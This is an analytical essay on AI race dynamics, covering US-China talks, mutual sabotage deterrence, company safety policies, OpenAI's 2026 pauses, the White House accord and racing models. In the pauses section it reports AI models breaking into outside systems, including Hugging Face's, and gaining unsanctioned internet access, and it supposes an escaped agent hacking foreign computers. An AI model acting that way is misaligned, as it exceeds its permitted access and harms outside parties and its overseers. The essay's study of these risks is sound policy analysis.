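Losing control of AI is a danger that has no counterpart in earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues expect that rival states will feel pressure to skip precautions and will also want AI that serves their own power. Such systems could be dangerous even if they did exactly what their makers wanted. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is a forecast of behaviour rather than catastrophe, but it shows that the worry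 is common among specialists.

### How each side answers the other

Opponents of racing can reasonably reply to the claim that a lead improves safety by noting that three months is very little time to work on a problem nobody knows how to solve. A government may need longer than that to decide to slow down. Opponents can also question whether the winner would stay free. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator inside the United States.

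Rendall and colleagues recommend that Washington put more effort into safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. Supporters of racing can answer that their critics have no way to make China hold back. No government has yet shown how it would verify a halt to frontier AI development, and a promise that nobody can check gives little assurance when the prize is so large. But Rendall and colleagues do not ask Washington to stop building AI, so an objection to a one-sided pause leaves much of their case unanswered.

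A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to disagree about. Let p be the chance that the United States finishes first and q the risk that the winner, whichever country it is, loses control. With the payoffs of the 2013 model, and e as American enmity, the expected value to the United States is

(1 − q) × (1 − e(1 − p)).

In an invented example, holding back gives the United States a 50 percent chance of finishing first and a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it races and China does not react, its chance of finishing first rises to 80 percent and the risk to 20 percent. If China speeds up in response, the chance is 60 percent and the risk is 30 percent.

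| American choice | China's reaction to a race | Value at enmity 0.2 | Value at enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Race | Does not speed up | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Race | Speeds up | 0.64 | 0.42 |

Racing is the better choice when enmity is above about 0.34, provided China does not react. If China speeds up, restraint is better even for someone who considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. The result also depends on how much restraint reduces the American chance of finishing first. If that chance fell from 50 to 20 percent, the value of restraint at full enmity would drop to 0.18, and racing would be better whether or not China sped up.

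So the argument depends on how China would respond to American speed and to American restraint, and on how bad a Chinese success would be. The calculation leaves out war, which would count further against racing. It also assumes that China, if it won, would be as likely as the United States to lose control of its AI. The less careful Chinese developers are relative to American ones, the stronger the reason to race.

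### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes a way to prevent a bid for dominance without relying on trust. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to build AI that would give it lasting power over the others, its rivals disable the project, so a state that expects this has no reason to try. The rivals might begin with spying, move on to secret cyberattacks that sabotage the AI's training, and bomb the data centres as a last resort.

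The proposal could also reduce the risk of losing control. A government that fears defeat may accept a high chance of disaster. Its rivals would suffer the same disaster but would not share the gains if the project succeeded, so they have good reason to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that this kind of deterrence already exists, because AI projects are easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable. States could agree on the steps by which sabotage would escalate, put data centres far from cities, and let one another see enough to tell an ordinary project from a bid for dominance.

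Critics doubt the comparison with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that it is hard to know when a rival has crossed a red line. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project may look like any other large computing job. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for clear proof, or attack a harmless data centre if it acts on suspicion. Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, accepts the general idea but examines what must change for it to meet the usual conditions for deterrence, such as a clear red line and a credible threat.

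Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers can keep copies of a model in many places and repair damaged equipment, so an attack might delay the project by only a few months. If the project depended on a new algorithm, the attack would not destroy the knowledge of it. Rendall and colleagues note that analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would be enough. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would risk the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

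The timing of the threat also differs. In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after an attack, so a government that did nothing was safe. Under the proposal, a government threatens to attack first, in response to research. Two countries that accept this logic must both keep watching for the moment to strike, and each may misread the other's preparations. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) discuss this question of stability in their commentary on the proposal, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

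The plan works only if data centres remain vulnerable to rival states, but the same strategy calls for better security so that terrorists and criminals cannot steal powerful models. Good protection against thieves would also keep out many saboteurs.

Despite these objections, the threat of sabotage could still make a government hesitate to start a crash programme, even if neither side is sure that sabotage would work. But small, secret attacks, which would delay a project, are a more credible threat than large ones that might stop it for good. At best, the threat would give governments time to reach an agreement.

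### The record of talks

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024. They issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions. That November, at a meeting in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The statement on nuclear weapons was a clear commitment on the most dangerous possible use of AI, but it was easy to make. Neither government wanted to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and neither accepted any inspection. A computer can also influence that decision without making it, for example by producing a false warning of an attack. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in *China-US launch AI dialogue*, thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic.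 He would prefer that the two countries agree on detailed red lines and then bring in Britain, France and Russia.

Formal talks on AI risk then stopped for two years. They resumed as a result of Trump's visit to Beijing on May 13–15, 2026, when he and Xi agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. The two sides described its purpose differently. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, while Xie's remarks suggested a broader discussion of safety.

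Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. In September, Chinese and American officials discussed AI alongside their trade negotiations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At a meeting in Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed a system for warning each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not include chip controls. Excluding them probably made agreement easier, but it also left the main dispute unaddressed.

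Xi visited Washington a few days later, and the two governments announced the channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes from both announcements, which were almost identical. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it the AI Dialogue and promised the exchange "in November 2026". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

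The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, warns that one country might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack by the other. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and broke into Chinese computers, a quick message from Washington might persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered the break-in.

An incident channel works only if somebody decides that an event is serious enough to report, whereas the Cold War hotline carried whatever the leaders wanted to tell each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear what would count as an incident or what each side would tell the other. A private company would usually discover the problem first, so its government may not know about it. Both governments also have reasons to stay silent, because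 reporting an escaped system is embarrassing and reveals what the system can do.

Chinese officials seem to have understood this. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, cites people involved in the negotiations who said that there was too little time in September and that specific questions would wait until November. The commentary suggests that the two sides first define a major risk, then agree on which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what happens if one side doesn't. It also supports giving other countries a say.

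### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the Dialogue met as planned. When asked on October 8 for the date of its first meeting, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. On November 10 Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the Dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due and that neither government had explained who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

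Trump and Xi met on November 19. Five days later, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the Dialogue as planned for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate Dialogue meeting that month, or any result from one.

Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. This goes beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But he described the pledge once as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only major operations. The difference is large because armed forces already use automated systems that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the pledge would work.

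In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Their dispute over chips also remained unresolved, Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The two leaders plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

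The United States and China have discussed AI safety despite their open rivalry, but it is not yet clear that such talks make anyone more careful. Nothing the two governments have agreed to so far would delay a model, limit its abilities or let one country inspect the other's work.

### Safety work that rivals can share

Some safety research would help a rival build more powerful AI, which gives each government a reason to keep it secret. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is a serious problem, including whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a partner an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and shared protocols may be suitable for cooperation.

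Verification here means technical ways to check a claim about an AI system. One country might, for example, prove how much computing power it used for a training run without revealing the model. Methods like this do little to make AI more capable, and both sides need to trust them, so it makes sense for the two countries to develop them jointly. Sharing them still carries some risk, since a device installed in a data centre to monitor chips could also be used for spying. Protocols are agreed procedures that set out, for example, what a developer should test before release or when it should report an incident. A country can explain its procedures without handing over its models.

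Other kinds of safety work do worse by the same criteria. A detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain useful information about making one. Letting foreign researchers examine an unreleased model could expose how it works. Alignment research is the hardest case, because a system that reliably does what its makers want is also more useful to them, including in war.

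Rendall and colleagues nevertheless favour sharing solutions to alignment, because no country benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that hinder unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks made Soviet weapons safer without making them more destructive. Some alignment methods, such as a way to detect that a model is deceiving its makers, may similarly make a rival's AI safer without making it more capable. Others would also make it more capable. The argument for sharing them is strongest if losing control is a greater danger than what a rival would do with an obedient system.

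Several Chinese specialists want cooperation of about the same scope. Xiao considers a sweeping agreement unrealistic and proposes technical exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and common terms for describing risks. Cai adds that China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone. Bessent's planned exchange on testing could meet these requirements if the two sides compared procedures and kept their most sensitive test questions secret.

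Common procedures and warnings would reduce accidents, but they would not limit how fast either country builds AI. Verification research could do more, because neither government will limit its training runs based only on the other's promise to do the same. If they ever want to agree on a limit, they will need a method of checking compliance that both already trust.

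## Competing AI companies and the accord of September 2026

A few private companies own the AI systems that Washington and Beijing are discussing, and these companies compete for customers, money and staff. Each has made promises about safety, and in September 2026 six American companies made joint ones. The catastrophe at issue is humanity losing control of AI. A company that wants to avoid it has to decide how careful to be when caution could let close rivals overtake it.

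### Why companies that want to be careful might not be

In industries such as pharmaceuticals, a company gains by reaching the market early, but regulators, courts and customers would punish it for selling a dangerous product. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued that these pressures are weaker for AI companies. Customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is, and a company may be overconfident about its own product. Much of the harm could fall on people other than the company and its customers, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company or insurer could pay.

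Competition weakens the incentives that remain. As in the prisoner's dilemma, companies may match one another's cuts in safety work, and this can continue until winning is barely worth the risk. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem. They acknowledge that the argument depends on a real advantage from being first, but latecomers to a market often do better because they can copy the leader's work.

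They use "cooperation" to mean that each company keeps its safety work above an acceptable level because it expects the others to do the same. The companies would still compete to build better systems.

The two-company game shows what cooperation requires. In the version where distrust was the obstacle, mutual care gives each company 3 points, care against a hasty rival gives 1, and haste gives 2 whatever the rival does. If company A thinks that B will take care with probability p, A can expect 3p + (1 − p) points from taking care and 2 from hurrying. Care is the better choice when p is above one half. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make cooperation more likely, here with invented numbers:

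- High trust: each company is more confident that the other will take care, so p is higher.
- Shared upside: mutual care is worth more, say 4 points instead of 3.
- Low exposure: a careful company loses less if its rival hurries, and gets 1.5 points instead of 1.
- Low advantage: hurrying past a careful rival pays less, say 1 point instead of 2.
- Shared downside: mutual haste is worse for both, at 1.5 points instead of 2.

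Any one of these changes to the points lowers the confidence A needs from one half to one third. But trust alone cannot help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A scores more by hurrying whatever B does.

American chemical companies tried to regulate themselves through a programme called Responsible Care, and nuclear plant operators did so through an institute that inspects plants and spreads good practice. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation. Askell and colleagues suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties, while the chemical programme lacked such oversight.

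### What the companies say they will do about rivals

In 2018 OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it would confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, which presumably means more protective than the rival's.

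The clause drew criticism, as Fortune (2025) reported. Its conditions would limit it considerably if OpenAI applied them strictly, because a second poorly guarded system normally adds to the danger from the first. But OpenAI itself judges whether they are met, and it would do so when it was falling behind competitors. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework, which contains the clause, was still the basis of the company's approach in May 2026. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework.

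Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 originally required it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. PC Gamer reported that version 3.0, released on February 24, 2026, dropped the explicit references to pausing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do, and Anthropic argued that it would fall behind if it slowed down. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), begins with recommendations for the whole industry and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

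Google DeepMind likewise wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

These policies fit the 2019 argument well, but companies that expect to gain from racing could use the same reasoning as companies that would sincerely prefer to stop, and an outsider cannot easily tell them apart. Conditional promises can also support cooperation, but only if they work in both directions. For example, a company could promise to strengthen its safeguards whenever its rivals strengthen theirs. OpenAI's clause lets it lower its requirements in response to a careless rival, which gives that rival no reason to improve.

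### OpenAI's pauses

Despite these policies, OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI made the changes because one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and because another AI system, Astra, might have reached OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability.

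In the second, broader pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers meant to contain them.

A leading company can therefore stop without waiting for a treaty, a law or its competitors. But these pauses were short, and OpenAI had strong reasons of its own for them. A model that hacks outsiders exposes the company that built it to lawsuits and embarrassment, whatever its rivals do. OpenAI restarted once it had repaired its controls, so it never had to decide whether to stay paused for months while others advanced.

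The September pause did not stop the rest of the business either. Basu (2026) writes in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that on September 29 OpenAI presented many new products and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. The same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company paused only after the harm had begun.

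### The White House accord

Also on September 29, Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence together with the leaders of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The title again used "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, and xAI belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that companies training and deploying leading models should establish:

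1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that somebody acts on the findings.

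The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties, though it leaves open turning the four layers into law. It does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Supporters saw the accord as evidence that the industry can govern itself. Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). His adviser David Sacks said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, argued that companies earn trust through safety. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, was more measured, calling the accord "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions about governing AI unanswered (Londono, 2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier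 AI Is an Innovative Solution*).

Critics could point to how much the companies still control. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that they can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who has called for the industry to slow down, signed the accord but called it only "a start". He told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber and colleagues.

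The accord could still make individual companies more careful. Three of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached outside systems during tests, and better controls might prevent a repeat. A board that receives a bad audit would also find it harder to claim later that nobody had warned it. But the accord does less to change what the companies expect of one another, because they cannot see their rivals' audits and a company that breaks its promise pays no fine. In this respect, the accord is closer to the chemical industry's earlier programme of self-regulation than to the nuclear institute.

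### How much delay a racing lab will accept

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what difference a limit on the speed of AI development could make in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The paper models a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each devote 5 percent of their computing power to safety research and choose how to divide the rest between serving customers and making models more capable. A lab that devotes more to capability research finishes sooner.

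A catastrophe at any one of the three labs destroys what all of them hoped to gain. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model and some from training a stronger one. Safety research reduces both, and a year of it at the 5 percent level cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64 percent. Slower labs therefore know more about safety when they reach each stage, but they also spend longer exposed to its dangers. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge outweighs the longer exposure unless the labs are already moving very slowly.

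The labs also compete for a commercial prize worth as much as all their other stakes combined. Arriving first helps a lab win it but does not guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three were level. An eleven-day stop like OpenAI's would reduce a lab's odds against each rival by less than 3 percent, so it is a weak test of whether a company would accept a long delay.

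Gan finds the speed each lab chooses by calculating how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before the lab accepts the delay. Gan measures danger by the cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Suppose one lab arrives a month later while its rivals keep their speed. Waiting for its income lowers the lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent, and the smaller chance of winning the prize lowers it by another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. The lab's system accounts for only a third of the industry's danger, so its delay reduces that danger by only a third as much as a delay by all three labs would. The lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by all three would lower H by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 0.083.

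In general, with N labs, a monthly cost of waiting r, a sensitivity κ of the prize to a head start and a prize share π, each lab requires a reduction of

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here N is 3, r is 0.0025, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5.

A common rule delays all three labs together, so none loses ground to the others and each benefits from the whole reduction in danger. A month's delay is then worthwhile if it lowers H by at least 0.0025, about one thirty-third of the reduction a racing lab requires.

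The labs slow down until another month of delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe too little to be worthwhile. Racing labs reach that point when another month would cut the probability from 75 to about 73 percent. Under a common rule, they keep slowing down until another month would barely reduce it. The table shows the results.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
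|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

The unlimited common rule nearly halts capability research, and takeoff still ends after 69 months only because computing power keeps doubling every six months. A government might more plausibly impose a one-year delay, which removes 28 of the 75 percentage points.

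Danger also rises in the table with the number of labs, because each extra lab is another rival whose prize the others can take. The same formula implies that a single lab would move as slowly as three labs under a common rule. But this model, like the 2013 racing model, leaves out what a monopoly might do with its power.

### Where the numbers come from

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. None of the percentages above is a forecast. Gan also tries a lower risk of 25 percent for racing, the figure another group of forecasters gave for an AI takeover by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. In surveys, the median AI researcher puts the risk at only 5 to 10 percent, though those estimates do not assume that the labs develop AI at full speed.

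Gan also assumes, rather than predicts, that racing labs devote half their computing power to capability research, and sets κ at the value that makes them choose that share. This matters for the claim that the prize for speed is the main reason for racing. Removing the prize closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab already counts all the danger it creates, removing the prize closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The average of the two figures is 65 percent, and in the lower case the average is 44 percent. The prize and the labs' failure to count all the danger they create reinforce each other, so dividing the blame between them is somewhat arbitrary.

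The benefit of delay depends most on what safety researchers learn in the meantime. If they learned nothing, each extra month would only prolong the danger, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down. The model also assumes the danger ends with the takeoff period, and it leaves out income from customers and any loss to the public from getting better AI later. For readers who doubt that safety research will progress steadily, or who expect large benefits from arriving early, the 69-month figure deserves less weight than the explanation of why racing labs go faster than they would choose to go together.

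### When one lab slows down alone

Suppose one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace while the other two choose their own. Its rivals cut capability research only from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, probably because a lab so far behind is hardly competing for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction that a common rule would achieve. The careful lab gives up almost any chance of the prize and still faces most of the danger, because the other two continue to create it.

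A voluntary promise by all three would not last either, because each could gain a large advantage by secretly speeding up again (a commitment problem). This conclusion is more pessimistic than that of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which competitors slow down when a firm convincingly commits to safety. In Gan's model, rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. If the prize is small compared with the labs' other stakes, rivals respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

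These results support Anthropic's argument that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone, but they do not show that slowing down would be useless. Eighteen percentage points is a large reduction in the chance of a catastrophe. The labs count only their own losses, so restraint that isn't worthwhile for a lab could still greatly benefit everyone else.

Gan also applies the model to the accord. Audits might lead the companies to do more safety work, but each would gain as much as before by speeding up. If every company raised the share of its computing power for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk under racing would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The reduction is limited partly because the companies would feel safer and raise capability research to 75 percent of their computing power, all that remained. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

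A fivefold increase in safety work would thus achieve slightly more than one lab holding back almost completely, and no company would have to give up the race. The accord would help a good deal if it produced such an increase, but it does not require the companies to spend any particular amount on safety.

### Publishing everything

In the model, the race also slows if every lab immediately publishes its discoveries about capabilities. No lab can then get ahead, so working faster no longer improves its chance of winning the prize. Each lab's research also makes every other lab's systems more capable, so a lab that speeds up faces all the extra danger instead of a third of it. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone setting a limit.

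Publication would be less complete in practice. A lab that published its results three months late would keep a three-month head start, which would restore part of the contest. It could also keep its best methods private, which outsiders would find hard to detect. Published methods would reach Chinese companies too, and Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this part of the model. Criminals and terrorists would also get them, a danger the model does not cover because its catastrophe comes from AI systems that pursue unintended goals.

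The companies that would have to publish their discoveries also have investors who are paying for an advantage. According to a Reuters report that Basu cites, Anthropic's draft share prospectus described a path to a value above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company that gave away every discovery would have trouble justifying such a valuation. Requiring all the companies to publish would remove this obstacle, but the requirement might be as hard to enforce as a limit on speed.

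Companies can more easily publish safety research and show outsiders how much computing power they devote to safety. Doing so does not reveal how to build a stronger AI system, so it would not stop a lab from getting ahead. These steps could help companies trust one another, but in this model they would not remove the reason to race.

### Competition and antitrust law

People have good reason to distrust agreements between rivals. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective action problem. The companies would all be better off if they kept prices high, and the public benefits because they fail to cooperate. Competition in AI similarly lowers prices, speeds up useful inventions and lets customers leave a company whose product is unreliable or whose owners abuse their position. Companies that learned to cooperate on safety might use the same meetings to protect their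 profits.

The common rule in Gan's model illustrates the problem because it sets the pace that maximises the labs' combined profits, as a cartel would. The labs' interest overlaps with the public's here, since a catastrophe would ruin both. But the public also benefits from getting better medicines or cheaper software early, and the labs' profits only partly reflect that benefit.

American law allows some cooperation among competitors. Courts judge many joint research projects and technical standards under a "rule of reason", examining an agreement's effects on competition before deciding whether it is legal. Safety standards like those the accord envisages could pass this test, though Gan cites a law firm's warning that even the regular meetings may raise antitrust concerns. An agreement to delay new models is legally riskier because it directly restricts what the companies compete to provide.

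The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put this case to a group of antitrust experts. The Chamber, a business lobby, published their answers without names. Nearly all opposed a special exemption from Congress. Most thought existing law could handle genuine safety cooperation but wanted the antitrust agencies to explain what they would allow, for example by answering companies' requests for an opinion on a planned agreement. One noted that industries had long used safety to justify standards that restricted competition.

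Another expert doubted that courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 ruling against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, and the court rejected its defence that cheap engineering was dangerous. AI companies could argue that their situation is different because a catastrophe would destroy the market itself, but they would be taking a considerable legal risk. Guidance from the agencies would reduce but not remove that risk, since an agency can change its position and private parties can also sue.

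The law is therefore most favourable to cooperation on testing and controls, which leaves the reward for speed in place. It is least favourable to the agreement that would reduce the danger most in Gan's model. A limit set by government would avoid much of this difficulty, because companies obeying it would not be making a private agreement to restrict competition. One of the Chamber's experts favoured regulation before release, arguing that the major developers had already shown they would not ensure safety by themselves. The accord's suggestion of future laws covers only the four layers of controls and audits, so even if Congress made these compulsory, each company would still decide how fast to go.

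## Political camps in the argument over AI

Companies would take a legal risk by agreeing among themselves to limit the speed of AI development, but a government could impose such a limit. Whether the American government does so depends partly on several political camps that want different things from AI. If hostility between these camps blocks rules that most people would accept, it could make humanity more likely to lose control of AI, even if it makes no company less careful.

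### What the camps believe

One camp wants AI to advance faster. Its members expect AI to bring cures, inventions and wealth, so they believe every year of delay means more deaths and less progress. They also fear that governments will use regulation to control people, and that large companies will use it to keep out small ones. *A guide to the AI tribes*, by micheljusten, traces the camp to effective accelerationism, a movement that emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Fewer people use that label now, but the "Tech Right" shares much of the movement's outlook. Its best-known figures include the investor Marc Andreessen and Trump's adviser David Sacks.

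The AI safety camp fears companies will build systems nobody can control, but its members disagree about the remedy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in the 1990s wanted superintelligence as soon as possible, now wants to shut down its development. Others think a careful company among the leaders can do essential research, set a standard its rivals feel pressure to match, and warn governments of danger. Some therefore regard Anthropic as hypocritical, while others see it as one of the best hopes for safety.

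One camp is concerned with the harm that AI already does. Its researchers found racial bias in facial recognition and in software that courts use when deciding prison sentences. The camp has also long objected to the exploitation of workers who prepare training data, and its more recent complaints concern copyright, energy and water use, and the effect of AI on critical thinking. The AI Now Institute, which belongs to this camp, argues that investment in AI concentrates power in a few hands. In its 2025 report, the institute also objects that AGI has become "the argument to end all other arguments", because such a grand goal can seem to justify whatever AI companies want.

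Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to transform society the way electricity and the internet did. They see no reason to treat it as a new species or an impending superintelligence. The guide does not call their supporters a tribe. It defines a tribe as people who see AI as more than a new product, share basic assumptions, feel some camaraderie and have their own events, funders or forums. The guide's author discloses working for an organisation that receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) instead divides the field into six factions, two of them populist.

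Some of these disagreements are about forecasts rather than values. Hyperdimensional's *How I Approach AI Policy* says that some people in the debate expect AI to do all human mental work soon, while others dismiss the idea. Someone who wants faster progress might change sides if they expected AI to escape human control next year, and a safety advocate might stop worrying if they expected only better chatbots.

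### Alliances and campaign money

In July 2025, Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to penalise states that regulated AI. Their opponents included Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene on the right and Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren on the left. Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz announced a compromise, but Blackburn abandoned it in less than a day, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. The Senate then rejected the measure by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates how much senators agreed, since Cruz himself voted against the measure once he had lost.

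A second attempt, in November, also failed. In December Trump bypassed Congress with an order that told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws. The alliance had been able to stop a bill, but its members had no shared alternative to propose.

For the November 2026 elections, the camps raised money through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns but may not give money to candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes the two main networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated group, according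 to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*.

Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

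By Gage's count, the Tech Right's groups spent $27.9 million, less than the $44.4 million spent by the safety and populist groups. The industry's camp had not run out of money, as Leading the Future still had just over $20 million left at the end, Stan reports. All 11 of the populist groups' targets lost, but such records are a poor measure of influence. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows how a cryptocurrency network could claim to have won about 92 percent of its races. It won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

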